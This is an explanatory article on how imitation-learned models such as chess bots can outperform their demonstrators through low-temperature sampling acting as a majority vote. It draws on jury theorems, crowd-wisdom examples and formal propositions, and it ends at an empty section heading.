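# How a model that imitates many imperfect people can outperform each of them: majority voting and low-temperature sampling

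## Learning from many imperfect people

Imitation learning trains an AI system on records of what people did, so that it can predict what a person would do next and then do that. A chess model, for example, is trained on millions of human games until it predicts the next move well. Nobody tells it which moves were good. One might expect a model trained only on weak players' games to play weak chess.

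That expectation fails in at least one well-documented case. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one chess model on games between players rated 1000 or lower, and another on games between players rated 1300 or lower. At the right setting, both models played at a rating of about 1500, above everyone whose games they were trained on. The researchers did not reward the models for winning or give them any information about ratings or the rules of chess.

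A chess site computes a player's rating from their results, and a higher rating means a stronger player. The games came from Lichess, a free chess site where the mean rating was 1525 in 2020, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). It is puzzling that the models rose at all, though they only went from the lower part of this amateur site to about its middle, far below grandmaster strength.

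The proposed answer is that the model in effect takes a majority vote. If it has learned what many people would do in a position and plays the move most of them would choose, it avoids mistakes that only a few of them would make.

### What an imitator learns

Most papers call the people in the training data "experts", but the word doesn't suit chess players rated 1000. A more neutral word is "demonstrator", meaning a person or simulated person whose choices the model learns to predict. The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) credits to Pomerleau's work of 1991. Behaviour cloning trains the model to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation.

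The method is popular partly because people can demonstrate many things they cannot put into words. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) that this can take thousands or millions of attempts. An imitator avoids this trial and error but receives no score for its actions.

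Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Suppose that a position early in the game appears a thousand times in the training data, with White's queen under attack. White retreated the queen in 600 of those games, counterattacked in 250, and missed the threat and pushed a pawn in 150. For each game, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the move White played. A model that gives 90% to the retreat and 5% to each of the other moves has an average penalty of about 1.26, because its penalty is large whenever White played one of the rarer moves. A model that gives the three moves 60%, 25% and 15% has an average penalty of about 0.94, which is the lowest possible. Training to reduce the penalty therefore pushes the model towards the actual split among the players, including their blunders.

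No single record contains that split. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a car at a crossroads, where the data show only that the driver chose to turn right, not that this driver turns right 80% of the time. The model learns the proportions from many single choices. When those choices come from many people, a perfectly trained imitator reproduces the average of all their policies, called the mixture of demonstrators.

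A language model is a policy in the same sense. The situation is the text so far, and the possible actions are the tokens (words or pieces of text) that could come next. Zhang and colleagues' chess models, called ChessFormer, are small language models. They read a game as text in standard chess notation and write the next move symbol by symbol.

Even a very good imitator often fails to predict the move a particular person will play. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite the name, set a new record for predicting human chess moves. Its model, which was given both players' ratings, predicted the move played 57.1% of the time. Some of the remaining 43% must be due to the model's shortcomings, but a good part is presumably because players of equal strength choose different moves in the same position.

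### From probabilities to a move

The same trained model can play differently depending on how it turns probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% into a single move. It can sample, which means drawing a move at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the position above, it will then save its queen most of the time and push the pawn in 15% of games, as often as the demonstrators did. Or it can take the mode, the single most probable move, in which case it retreats the queen every time and never blunders by pushing the pawn.

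A setting called temperature moves a model between these two methods. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely options, until near 0 only the mode remains. Always taking a language model's most probable next token is called greedy decoding and is equivalent to a temperature of zero. The "right setting" for the ChessFormer models was a temperature very close to zero.

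The most likely action is not always the best choice, though. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained an agent to play a first-person shooting game by imitating human players. Sampling the movement keys and the mouse made the agent move in unnatural jerks, so for those they took the most likely action. But the agent made a decision 16 times a second, and at almost any given instant a human player is most likely not firing. An agent that always took the most likely action would hardly ever have fired, so they sampled firing, jumping and reloading instead.

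### The belief in a ceiling

Many researchers believe that a policy learned by imitation "can only perform as well as the demonstrator", as Pearce and Zhu put it in the same paper. They list this as a drawback and add that the policy may do worse in practice, since it only approximates the demonstrator.

The belief that imitators cannot outperform their demonstrators persisted after the 2024 chess result. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) states flatly that imitation learning "cannot surpass demonstrator performance". *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a limit on performance set by the quality of the demonstrations, even when imitation is perfect. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis are more careful. They write that people are often confused about how an imitator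 could outperform its expert, and answer that imitation generally does not aim to do this, although some systems add other mechanisms to achieve it. Some prominent arguments about the future direction of AI rest on a related idea. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect agents to reach superhuman ability mostly by learning from experience, and contrast this with an era of training on human data.

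The belief that an imitator cannot outperform the people it imitates is quite reasonable. The imitator receives no information about which moves were good, so it is hard to see how it could improve on them. In the simplest case, the belief is correct. If one player always answers a certain opening with the same bad move, a faithful copy of that player will do the same.

The phrase "the demonstrator" is misleading because large training sets rarely come from one person. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis define imitation learning as copying one or more skilled agents "collectively referred to as the expert", which simplifies the notation but treats many people as one. Pearce and Zhu first trained their agent on 95 hours of play that they had recorded from strangers on public game servers, then trained it further on a single strong player. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Taxonomy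 of Transcendence* that a language model learns to mimic a group rather than a person. A group can sometimes outperform each of its members.

*Transcendence*, a blog post by Zhang and Malach (2024) that shares its title with the paper, illustrates how this could happen. Ben, who has never played chess, plays against Shannon, a decent player rated 1400. The hall is full of players rated 1000 who all want Ben to win, and before each of Ben's moves everyone shouts a suggestion. When Ben's queen is in danger, some of them miss the threat and shout something useless, but more of them see it. Ben plays whichever move is loudest. Each person in the hall would blunder once or twice in a game, but as long as most of them don't blunder on the same move, Ben avoids nearly all of those blunders and plays competitively against Shannon.

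### A short history of the idea

The chess version of the idea goes back at least to Maia, a family of bots from 2020. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and their colleagues wanted a program that plays like a human of a given strength, so they trained nine models to predict human moves, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Each model plays the move it predicts a human is most likely to make, without looking ahead.

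When Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues released the Maia chess bots on Lichess, they noted in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that, as a side effect, each bot played above the level of the people it had learned from. They explained that playing the 1100 model is more like facing "a committee of 1100-rated players" than any one of them, because the players' idiosyncratic mistakes average out. They added that the bot still makes many human-like blunders.

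Their explanation refers to the "average move", which is slightly misleading because a bishop move and a pawn move can't be averaged. Maia plays the most common move, which makes its choice a vote. Pearce and Zhu ran into the problem with averaging in their shooting game, where an early version of the agent learned by a method that rewards averages. When it had a choice of two pathways, it headed for a point midway between them.

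For the Maia team this was an aside, and the idea seems to have attracted little attention for some years. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) asked whether human performance is a ceiling for systems that imitate humans, and found surprisingly little discussion of the question. The notable exception was a paper by Samuel Bowman, which gave other reasons for thinking that language models could exceed human performance: they train on far more text than anyone could read, and they often receive some reinforcement learning. Cunningham's essay lists five ways in which an imitator could win. The first is noise: people give different answers to the same question, so a machine that consistently gives their average answer will do better than the average person.

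Zhang and colleagues took up the question the following year and named the effect transcendence. They define it as a model earning a higher average reward on a set of test situations than its best demonstrator earns on the same set. Zhang and Malach say that their main inspiration was the weakest Maia bot, which had learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently played at around 1500. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives that bot's Lichess rating in fast games as 1487.

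Abreu and colleagues have since distinguished voting, which they call "skill denoising", from other ways a model might outperform all the people it imitates. Skill denoising depends on what kind of mistakes those people make. A model might also outperform them because each person writes mainly about what they know best, or because it combines facts that no one person knows all of.

### Idiosyncratic and shared errors

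Suppose a visitor asks a hundred passers-by the way to a museum. Forty know it and say to take the second street on the left. The other sixty guess. Fifteen of them say the first left, fifteen say straight on, fifteen say right, and fifteen say back to the station. A passer-by picked at random is more likely to be wrong than right, but the most common answer is correct, because it gets forty votes and no wrong answer gets more than fifteen.

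These errors are idiosyncratic, meaning that they differ from one person to the next. They can also differ from one occasion to the next, as when somebody who knows the way says "left" but means "right". So voting can help even with a single demonstrator's answers, provided that the slips vary. The example also shows that the winning answer does not need half of the votes. Choosing the option with the most votes, whatever its share, is called a plurality vote, and "majority vote" in AI papers usually means this.

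Now suppose the museum moved across town last spring and seventy of the hundred people have not heard. All seventy send the visitor to the old building. This is a shared error, a mistake so common in its situation that it is the most frequent answer. The thirty who know about the move lose the vote, so the visitor goes to the wrong building, and asking another thousand people would not help.

An imitator that always takes the likeliest action is in effect taking a majority vote among the people it learned from. It will drop the errors that vary from person to person and keep the ones that many people share. Chess players make both kinds. Anderson and colleagues suggested using the chess model Maia to separate the predictable blunders in a person's games, which many players of that strength would make, from the more random ones. Shared errors may well make up a larger proportion outside chess,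 since Abreu and colleagues remark that people who are not experts on a topic often hold the same misconceptions about it.

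## When a vote is better than the voters

The visitor looking for the museum got the right directions even though most of the passers-by did not know the way. How reliable such a vote is depends on how many people vote and how often each is right. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out the simplest case in 1785, with juries in mind.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each member votes for the correct option with the same probability p, and p is greater than one half. The members also vote independently, so knowing that one of them got it right doesn't make it any more or less likely that another did. Condorcet proved that under these assumptions a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority decision, and that its chance of doing so approaches 100% as the group grows. (The group sizes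 are odd numbers, which rules out ties.)

If three voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one voter.

Adding two voters changes the decision only if the first three split two to one and both new voters side with the minority. The first three are wrong by one vote 28.8% of the time, and both new voters are right 36% of the time, so they correct a wrong decision in 10.4% of cases. The first three are right by one vote 43.2% of the time, and both new voters are wrong 16% of the time, so they overturn a right decision in 6.9% of cases. The net gain is about 3.5 percentage points, which brings the accuracy of five voters to 68.3%. As long as p is above one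 half, an extra pair is more likely to correct a wrong decision than to overturn a right one, so every extra pair helps, whatever the size of the group.

These small gains add up. At p = 0.6, the majority is right 75.3% of the time with eleven voters and 97.9% of the time with 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With 101 tosses, the average is about 61 correct votes, and the actual number usually falls within five of that. A wrong decision needs 50 or fewer, which is rare. With eleven tosses, the average is between six and seven, and getting only five, which makes the decision wrong, is quite common.

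By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right. At p = 0.4, a single voter is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote is right only 24.7% of the time with 11 voters and 2.1% with 101, so it would be better to ask just one voter.

The same people can be right more than half the time on some questions and less than half the time on others. Suppose that everyone is right 60% of the time on four questions out of five, and 40% of the time on the fifth. A majority vote of a very large group will be right on almost all questions of the first kind and wrong on almost all of the second, so its accuracy levels off at 80%, compared with 56% for each person. For much the same reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the idea that very large groups are infallible and defends only the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better.

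A vote can also be more accurate than the average voter but less accurate than the best one. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time, which is better than their average of 70% but worse than the strongest voter alone. It takes about forty independent voters at 60% to match one voter at 90%. Transcendence, in which a model outperforms its best demonstrator, is therefore much harder to achieve than an improvement on the average, and it is easiest when the demonstrators are of similar strength.

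### More than two options

A chess position often has thirty or more legal moves, and a weak player may well find the best one less than half the time. Condorcet's condition then fails, but voting can still work. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) extended the theorem to plurality votes over any number of options. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. If the voters are independent, the correct option is then the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

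There is a short proof that the correct option is the most likely winner. In any result where a wrong option wins, swapping its votes with the correct option's makes the correct option win. The swapped result is more probable because more people make the more likely choice. This pairs every win for the wrong option with a more probable win for the correct one.

Suppose that in some position each player has a 30% chance of choosing the best move, and the other 70% is split evenly among ten wrong moves, at 7% each. In a vote among eleven such players, the best move wins outright about 59% of the time, and among 51 players it wins about 98% of the time. Voting helps because the players' mistakes are spread over many different moves. With 51 voters, the best move gets about fifteen votes on average, while each wrong move gets three or four.

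List and Goodin calculated how quickly a plurality vote improves for several ways voters might divide. The table gives the probability that the correct option wins, counting ties as failures.

| Chance that a voter picks each option (correct one first) | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 75.3% | 92.6% | 97.9% | nearly 100% |
| 51%, 49% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
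| 50%, 30%, 20% | 66.4% | 93.7% | 98.7% | nearly 100% |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.2% | 96.5% |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | 26.8% | 33.8% | 35.8% | 48.9% |

The correct option's lead over its nearest rival matters more than how often voters are right. Voters who are right 50% of the time, with their errors divided between two options, do far better as a group than voters who are right 51% of the time and whose errors all go to one option. In the last row, where the three options are almost equally popular, eleven voters do worse than a single voter, who is right 34% of the time. Votes this small end in ties or pick the wrong option so often that voting reduces accuracy until the group is much larger.

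Other voting rules can do slightly better by using more information. In the Borda count, each voter ranks all the options and gives more points to those ranked higher. With 51 voters who divide 40%, 30% and 30%, List and Goodin found that the correct option wins 76.0% of the time under the Borda count and 66.6% of the time under plurality. A model trained on ordinary game records can't achieve this gain, because the records include the move each player chose but not the player's second and third choices.

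### The margin between the top two options

The gap between the most popular option and the runner-up is called the margin. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, a study of voting over language models' answers, give a simple bound on how often a plurality vote fails to pick the most popular option. If there are n independent votes, k options and a margin of γ, the probability of failure is at most

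(k − 1) × e^(−nγ²/2).

We can derive the bound by comparing the most popular option with one rival at a time. Each vote scores +1 if it goes to the most popular option, −1 if it goes to the rival, and 0 otherwise. The expected score per vote is at least γ, so the expected total after n votes is at least nγ. The rival ties or beats the most popular option only if the actual total is zero or below. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent bounded quantities, the probability of this is at most e^(−nγ²/2). Summing over all k − 1 rivals gives the bound.

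In the example with a 30% move and ten 7% moves, the margin is 0.23. The bound gives a failure rate of at most 5% with 200 votes and at most 0.4% with 300. The bound is very cautious, since with 51 votes it is above 100%, while the true failure rate is about 2%.

The bound is more useful for showing how the number of votes needed depends on the margin. Because the formula contains the square of the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee. With a margin of two percentage points and ten rivals, it takes about 26,500 votes to guarantee a failure rate of at most 5%. The margin was 35 points in the position where White retreated an attacked queen in 600 games out of a thousand and counterattacked in 250. If those were the players' true tendencies, the chance that the retreat would not be the most popular move in a thousand games is less than one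 in a trillion trillion.

The bound applies to the most popular option, which may not be correct. For example, the vote that sent the visitor to the museum's old building was wrong despite a margin of 40 percentage points.

### Voting and averaging

In the best-known example of a wise crowd, people estimated a number rather than choosing between options. In *Vox Populi*, the statistician Francis Galton (1907) analysed a competition at a cattle show in the west of England, where visitors paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The median (middle) of the 787 legible guesses was 1207 lb, and Galton gave the true weight as 1198 lb.

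Both figures contain small errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's working papers and found that the median guess was 1208 lb and the ox weighed 1197 lb. The mean guess was exactly right, at 1197 lb. But a quarter of the competitors guessed 1162 lb or less and another quarter guessed 1236 lb or more, so about half missed by at least 35 lb.

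A plurality vote would have been useless here. Wallis notes that the competition had a single winner, and one vote for 1197 lb would have been very unlikely to win an election among 787 people. Voting relies on agreement, and people guessing a weight to the nearest pound rarely agree. Averaging can work even if nobody gives the right answer, as long as the guesses that are too high balance those that are too low. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) explains that the usual statistical account assumes people's guesses are unbiased, meaning that they scatter evenly around the truth. If everyone had overestimated the ox by about 50 lb, the average would have been about 50 lb too high.

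*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) sets out which methods suit which kinds of question. The mean needs answers on a numerical scale. The median needs only an order from lowest to highest, and it is less sensitive to wild guesses. A single guess of a million pounds would have doubled Galton's mean and barely moved the median. A plurality vote needs neither a scale nor an order, so it can be used to choose between candidates, nesting sites or chess moves. Galton's ox therefore illustrates how individual errors can cancel out, but it is not evidence about voting on chess moves.

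People often explain averaging with an identity from the social scientist Scott Page. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) states that the crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their guesses. Diversity here means the average squared distance between each guess and the crowd's mean. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 90, 105 and 120. Their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The mean guess is 105, so the diversity is 150, and the crowd's squared error is 175 − 150 = 25.

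Since diversity is never negative, the crowd's mean can't be worse than its average member by this measure, but it may not beat its best member. In the example, the person who guessed 105 did exactly as well as the crowd.

More diversity doesn't necessarily make a crowd more accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) correctly criticises Page for concluding that it does. The two terms on the right of the identity are linked, because a change that makes the guesses more diverse usually changes the individual errors too. If the third person guesses 150 instead of 120, diversity rises from 150 to 650, but the average individual error rises from 175 to 875, and the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to 225. More diversity helps only if the extra errors cancel or, in a vote, if they fall on different wrong options instead of the same one.

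### Votes on actual moves

Crowds voting on each move have played chess better than almost any of their members could have alone. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played one game over the internet against a "World" team of more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by plurality vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, played a similar game against more than 143,000 people, with the pieces starting on shuffled squares, and the crowd held him to a draw.

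However, the voters in the Kasparov game were far from independent. A panel of strong young players publicly recommended moves, and members of the World team argued over their analysis on an online forum. Someone who voted for a recommended move without studying the position added no new judgement. If many people did this, the 50,000 votes represented far fewer separate opinions, and the World's good moves may owe more to a few analysts than to the vote.

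According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion gives people more of the same information and arguments, which makes their votes less independent but usually makes each voter more competent. The crowd's play probably benefited from both the discussion and the voting, but we can't separate their effects from the results of two games. The players whose games make up a chess model's training data are closer to Condorcet's assumption of independence, because they meet a position in separate games and choose moves without consulting one another, although they may have learned the same bad habits from the same teachers.

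Computer programs allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter can stop them from consulting one another and control how they differ. In *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues (2014) held votes among programs that play the board game Go. They took Fuego, one of the best Go programs of the time, and made many variants by changing its settings at random. A team of variants then played against the original Fuego on a small 9×9 board, and the team chose each move by plurality vote. The original was stronger than any single variant.

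For comparison, they also built uniform teams, each made of copies of one variant. Fuego chooses its moves partly by random simulation, so the copies did not always play the same move. Each result came from 1,000 games. With two voters, both kinds of team won about 35% of their games, and with five voters about 40%. With 25 voters, the diverse team won 57% and the uniform teams won 45.9%.

The diverse team's result closely parallels transcendence, because a vote among weaker players beat a stronger player more often than not. The uniform teams also had 25 programs but lost more games than they won, so using more computation than a single program doesn't alone explain the result. The difference of eleven percentage points comes from having voters with different weaknesses.

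To explain the difference, Jiang and colleagues distinguish a program's fixed biases, which make it misjudge a position the same way every time, from the errors its random simulations add, which change from run to run. A vote among copies of one program removes the random errors but keeps the biases, since all the copies share them, while a vote among different programs can remove both. The researchers proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a uniform team of any size makes mistakes in a substantial share of positions, whereas a diverse team chooses the best move in almost every position once it is large enough. Similarly, asking one chess player the same question many times should remove the player's slips but not their misconceptions.

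The diverse team still lost 43% of its games, although the method approaches perfection in theory. Jiang and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the theorem is about choosing the best move in a single position, and a team that almost always does so can still lose a game through one bad move. Second, the variants all came from the same program, so they may all play some positions badly, whatever their settings.

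## How low temperature turns imitation into a vote

Jiang and colleagues' Go programs vote before every move. A chess model trained by imitation does not take a vote, because it is a single network that gives each possible move a probability and keeps no record of who played what. Zhang and colleagues worked out mathematically when such a network still picks the move that a vote would have picked, and when that is enough to beat the best person it learned from.

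### Many demonstrators, one policy

Suppose there are k demonstrators. Demonstrator i follows a policy fᵢ, and fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that this person chooses action y in situation x. Each training record comes from a random situation and a random demonstrator, with every demonstrator equally likely. The record shows the situation and the action but leaves out the person. Anyone who studied the records would therefore see a single policy, the mixture of demonstrators:

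m(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)].

Zhang and colleagues assume that the imitator has unlimited records and can represent any policy, so after training it matches the mixture exactly.

To compare policies, we need a reward r(x, y) that scores action y in situation x. In chess, it could be the probability of winning after the move. The quality of a policy f is its expected reward R(f), averaged over a set of test situations. Transcendence means that the imitator's R is higher than the best demonstrator's. The imitator only has to do better on average, not in every situation.

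### Why sampling gives only the average

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their argument with two demonstrators who choose among three actions. Only the middle action is good. The numbers below are invented to fit their picture.

| | Left (bad) | Middle (good) | Right (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstrator | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Second demonstrator | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| Mixture | 27.5% | 45% | 27.5% |

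If the good action earns 1 and the others earn 0, each demonstrator has an expected reward of 0.45. An imitator that samples from the mixture also chooses the good action 45% of the time, so its expected reward is the same.

The same is true in general. In a situation x, the imitator's expected reward is the sum of m(y|x) × r(x, y) over all actions y. If we replace m by its definition, the sum splits into k parts, one for each demonstrator, and each part is 1/k times what that demonstrator would expect to earn. Averaging over the test situations gives

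R(m) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(fₖ)].

A perfect imitator that samples at a temperature of 1 can't outperform its best demonstrator, because R(m) is an average of the demonstrators' R values. This is Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1. Sampling from the mixture amounts to picking a demonstrator at random and letting that person decide, so with three demonstrators who earn 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the imitator earns 0.6.

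The proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to appear in every situation. It also works if some demonstrators contribute a larger share of the data than others, as long as each one's share is the same in every situation, because a weighted average can't exceed the maximum either. The proof fails if the shares change with the situation, for example when people write mostly about what they know.

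Proposition 1 also applies to one decision at a time. Suppose a task has two steps and succeeds only if both are done right. One demonstrator always gets the first step right and the second wrong, and the other does the reverse, so neither ever succeeds. An imitator that looks only at the current step, and has learned each step from both people equally, succeeds a quarter of the time, so it beats both demonstrators without any change of temperature. An imitator that reads everything done so far doesn't have this advantage if each run in its training data is a complete run by one person. After a correct first step, its predictions match the only demonstrator who ever gets that step right, and that person always gets the second wrong. ChessFormer reads the whole game so far, so it is more like the second imitator, and Proposition 1 should be a fair guide to its games as well as its single moves.

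### The temperature formula

To do better than the average, the imitator has to change its probabilities before it draws an action. The usual formula, which *Power-SMC* (2026) gives for a language model's next token, raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ [p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T)].

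For example, a model might give four moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so their squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. These sum to 0.30, so the top move's new probability is 0.16 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.53. The table shows the same four moves at other temperatures.

| Temperature | First move | Second move | Third move | Fourth move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.5% | 28.2% | 23.0% | 16.3% |
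| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 53.3% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 78.8% | 18.7% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.6% | 5.3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula keeps the moves in the same order but raises the ratio between any two of their probabilities to the power 1/T. At T = 0.1, odds of 4 to 3 between the first two moves become about 18 to 1. At T = 0.001, the lowest temperature in the chess experiments, a model would choose a 30% move about 28 times as often as a 29.9% move, so even a very narrow lead is nearly decisive.

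Zhang and colleagues give a different formula in their paper, with each new probability proportional to the exponential of pᵢ/T. At a temperature of 1, the usual formula leaves the probabilities of the four moves unchanged, while this one makes them 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%. At 0.1, it gives the top move only 64%. But both formulas put all the probability on the mode as the temperature approaches zero (or split it evenly if several options tie for first place). The propositions about low temperature depend only on that limit, so they hold for either formula.

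A language model applies the formula to one token at a time, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from applying it to complete answers.

### When the mode beats the best demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues state in their Proposition 2 that the imitator beats its best demonstrator at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always taking the mixture's mode beats that demonstrator.

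As the temperature falls towards zero, the imitator's probabilities approach those of the policy that always picks the most probable output. The imitator's expected reward is a sum of fixed rewards weighted by these probabilities, so it approaches that policy's reward too. If that policy's reward is higher than the best demonstrator's, the imitator's must also be higher at some temperature above zero. The converse follows immediately because the range of temperatures includes zero.

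In the example with two demonstrators, the good action is the most likely one in their mixture, although each of them prefers a bad one. The imitator chooses the good action 57% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 85% at 0.2 and 99% at 0.1. An imitator of only one demonstrator would get worse as the temperature fell, because its most likely action is a bad one. The improvement requires both mixing the demonstrators, which makes the good action the most likely, and a low temperature, which makes the imitator choose it almost every time.

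Low temperature acts as a vote because it concentrates sampling on the mode of the mixture. The mode is the action that would win a plurality vote among a great many voters, each a randomly chosen demonstrator who picks an action from their own policy. As in List and Goodin's version of the jury theorem, the best action needs only more votes than any other action, not half of the total. Because the number of voters is effectively infinite, the better option never loses through an unlucky draw, as it can in a vote among eleven people.

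Always taking the mode can beat the best demonstrator even if the mode is sometimes wrong. Suppose the best demonstrator finds the best move in 60% of positions, and the mode is the best move in 70%. Taking the mode then does better overall, even though it guarantees a mistake in the other 30%, where sampling would sometimes have found the right move.

Abreu and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on GPT-2, a small language model, using facts about fictional people and places so that the model couldn't already know them. They simulated demonstrators who each believed a fixed share of the true facts and a random false version of every other fact. They trained the model on ten million short paragraphs in which the demonstrators stated their beliefs, then asked it to complete the facts. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single demonstrator, as Proposition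 1 predicts. With greedy decoding and 100 demonstrators who each had only 20% of the facts right, it completed more than 80% of the facts correctly.

The result clearly confirms the theory, but the conditions were ideal. The researchers drew each demonstrator's false beliefs independently, and that independence makes wrong answers scatter.

### One person's scattered slips

Zhang and colleagues also consider a single demonstrator who knows the best action in every situation but sometimes slips and picks an action completely at random. Their Proposition 3 is that an imitator of this person achieves transcendence at a low enough temperature.

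Suppose a player has thirty legal moves and picks one at random nine times out of ten, playing the best move otherwise. The best move then has a probability of 10% plus a thirtieth of the remaining 90%, or 13%, and every other move has a probability of 3%. The best move is the player's most likely choice, even though the player misses it 87% of the time. A model that imitates this player chooses the best move 39% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.2.

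Majority voting can remove the player's slips because they differ from one occasion to the next. The records contain many choices by the same person in the same situation, and each choice counts as a separate vote.

It therefore matters a great deal whether mistakes vary between occasions or only between people. The previous section described three voters, one right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, whose majority is right only 79.2% of the time. Suppose these three are demonstrators choosing between two moves, and each has the same chance of being right on every occasion and in every position. The mixture of the three then gives the right move a probability of 70% in every position. An imitator that samples from this mixture is right more often than the strongest demonstrator once its temperature falls below about 0.39, and one that always picks the most likely move is right every time.

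If instead each person has a fixed opinion about every position, repeated choices add no information. The mixture contains three opinions per position, and the most common one is right 79.2% of the time, so the imitator does worse than the strongest demonstrator at any temperature. Abreu and colleagues needed many demonstrators because their simulated people also never changed their minds, so only other people could outvote an error.

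Completely random slips are unrealistic, since most chess mistakes are moves that look good. But the right action can still be the mode when slips favor some wrong actions over others. Let s be the probability of a slip and c the largest share of slips that goes to any single wrong action. The right action has a probability of at least 1 − s, and no wrong action has a probability above s × c, so the right action is the mode if s × (1 + c) is less than 1. If half of all slips go to the same tempting move, the right action is the mode as long as the demonstrator slips less than two thirds of the time. If all slips go to that move, the limit is one half, as in Condorcet's two-option case.

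In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same condition to study good demonstrators who slip, but they drop the assumption of unlimited data. They prove that the number of recorded runs an imitator needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task, unless slips are rarer than about one per run. This is roughly because long runs without a slip are rare. A demonstrator who slips on 5% of steps gets through 40 steps without a slip 13% of the time, and through 200 steps less than once in 28,000 attempts. The recorded runs therefore contain extremely few examples of what to do late in a task when everything has gone well so far.

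Sriraman and colleagues also trained small language models to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The demonstrator was a nearly perfect model, but the researchers introduced an error at each token with 20% probability and replaced everything after the first error with random tokens. Imitators trained on the recorded runs failed completely. Imitators reached perfect accuracy when they attempted the sums themselves and were trained on what the same noisy demonstrator would write at each point.

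These slips were much more damaging than the ones in Proposition 3, since a single error ruined the rest of the run. A chess player who blunders keeps playing normally from a worse position, so the later moves are still useful evidence. But the exponential growth is a worst case that doesn't depend on errors ruining the rest of a run, so Proposition 3 guarantees nothing for any realistic amount of data.

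### Demonstrators with different strengths

Proposition 4 is about specialists. Zhang and colleagues divide the situations into k areas and give each area to one demonstrator, who always chooses the best action there and chooses at random everywhere else. If the test includes situations from at least two areas, an imitator achieves transcendence at a low enough temperature. (If it covered only one area, that area's specialist would already be perfect, and there would be nothing to beat.)

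With five specialists and thirty moves, the one specialist who knows the best move contributes 20% to its probability in the mixture. The other four spread the remaining 80% evenly over all thirty moves, so the best move ends up with 22.7% and each of the others with 2.7%. On a test that covers the five areas equally, each specialist finds the best move 22.7% of the time. An imitator does the same at a temperature of 1, but finds the best move every time at a temperature near zero.

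The right answer wins even if only one voter in five knows it, because the others spread their votes evenly across the possible answers. The model therefore doesn't need to be told who the specialist is.

The weak point of the result is its assumption that the other four players choose at random. If one of them always played the same wrong move in that position, it would tie with the best move at 22% each. If two of them always played it, it would win easily. Real people who don't know an answer seldom choose at random, so Proposition 4 shows that a small informed minority can win, but not that it usually will.

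### How many votes a temperature is worth

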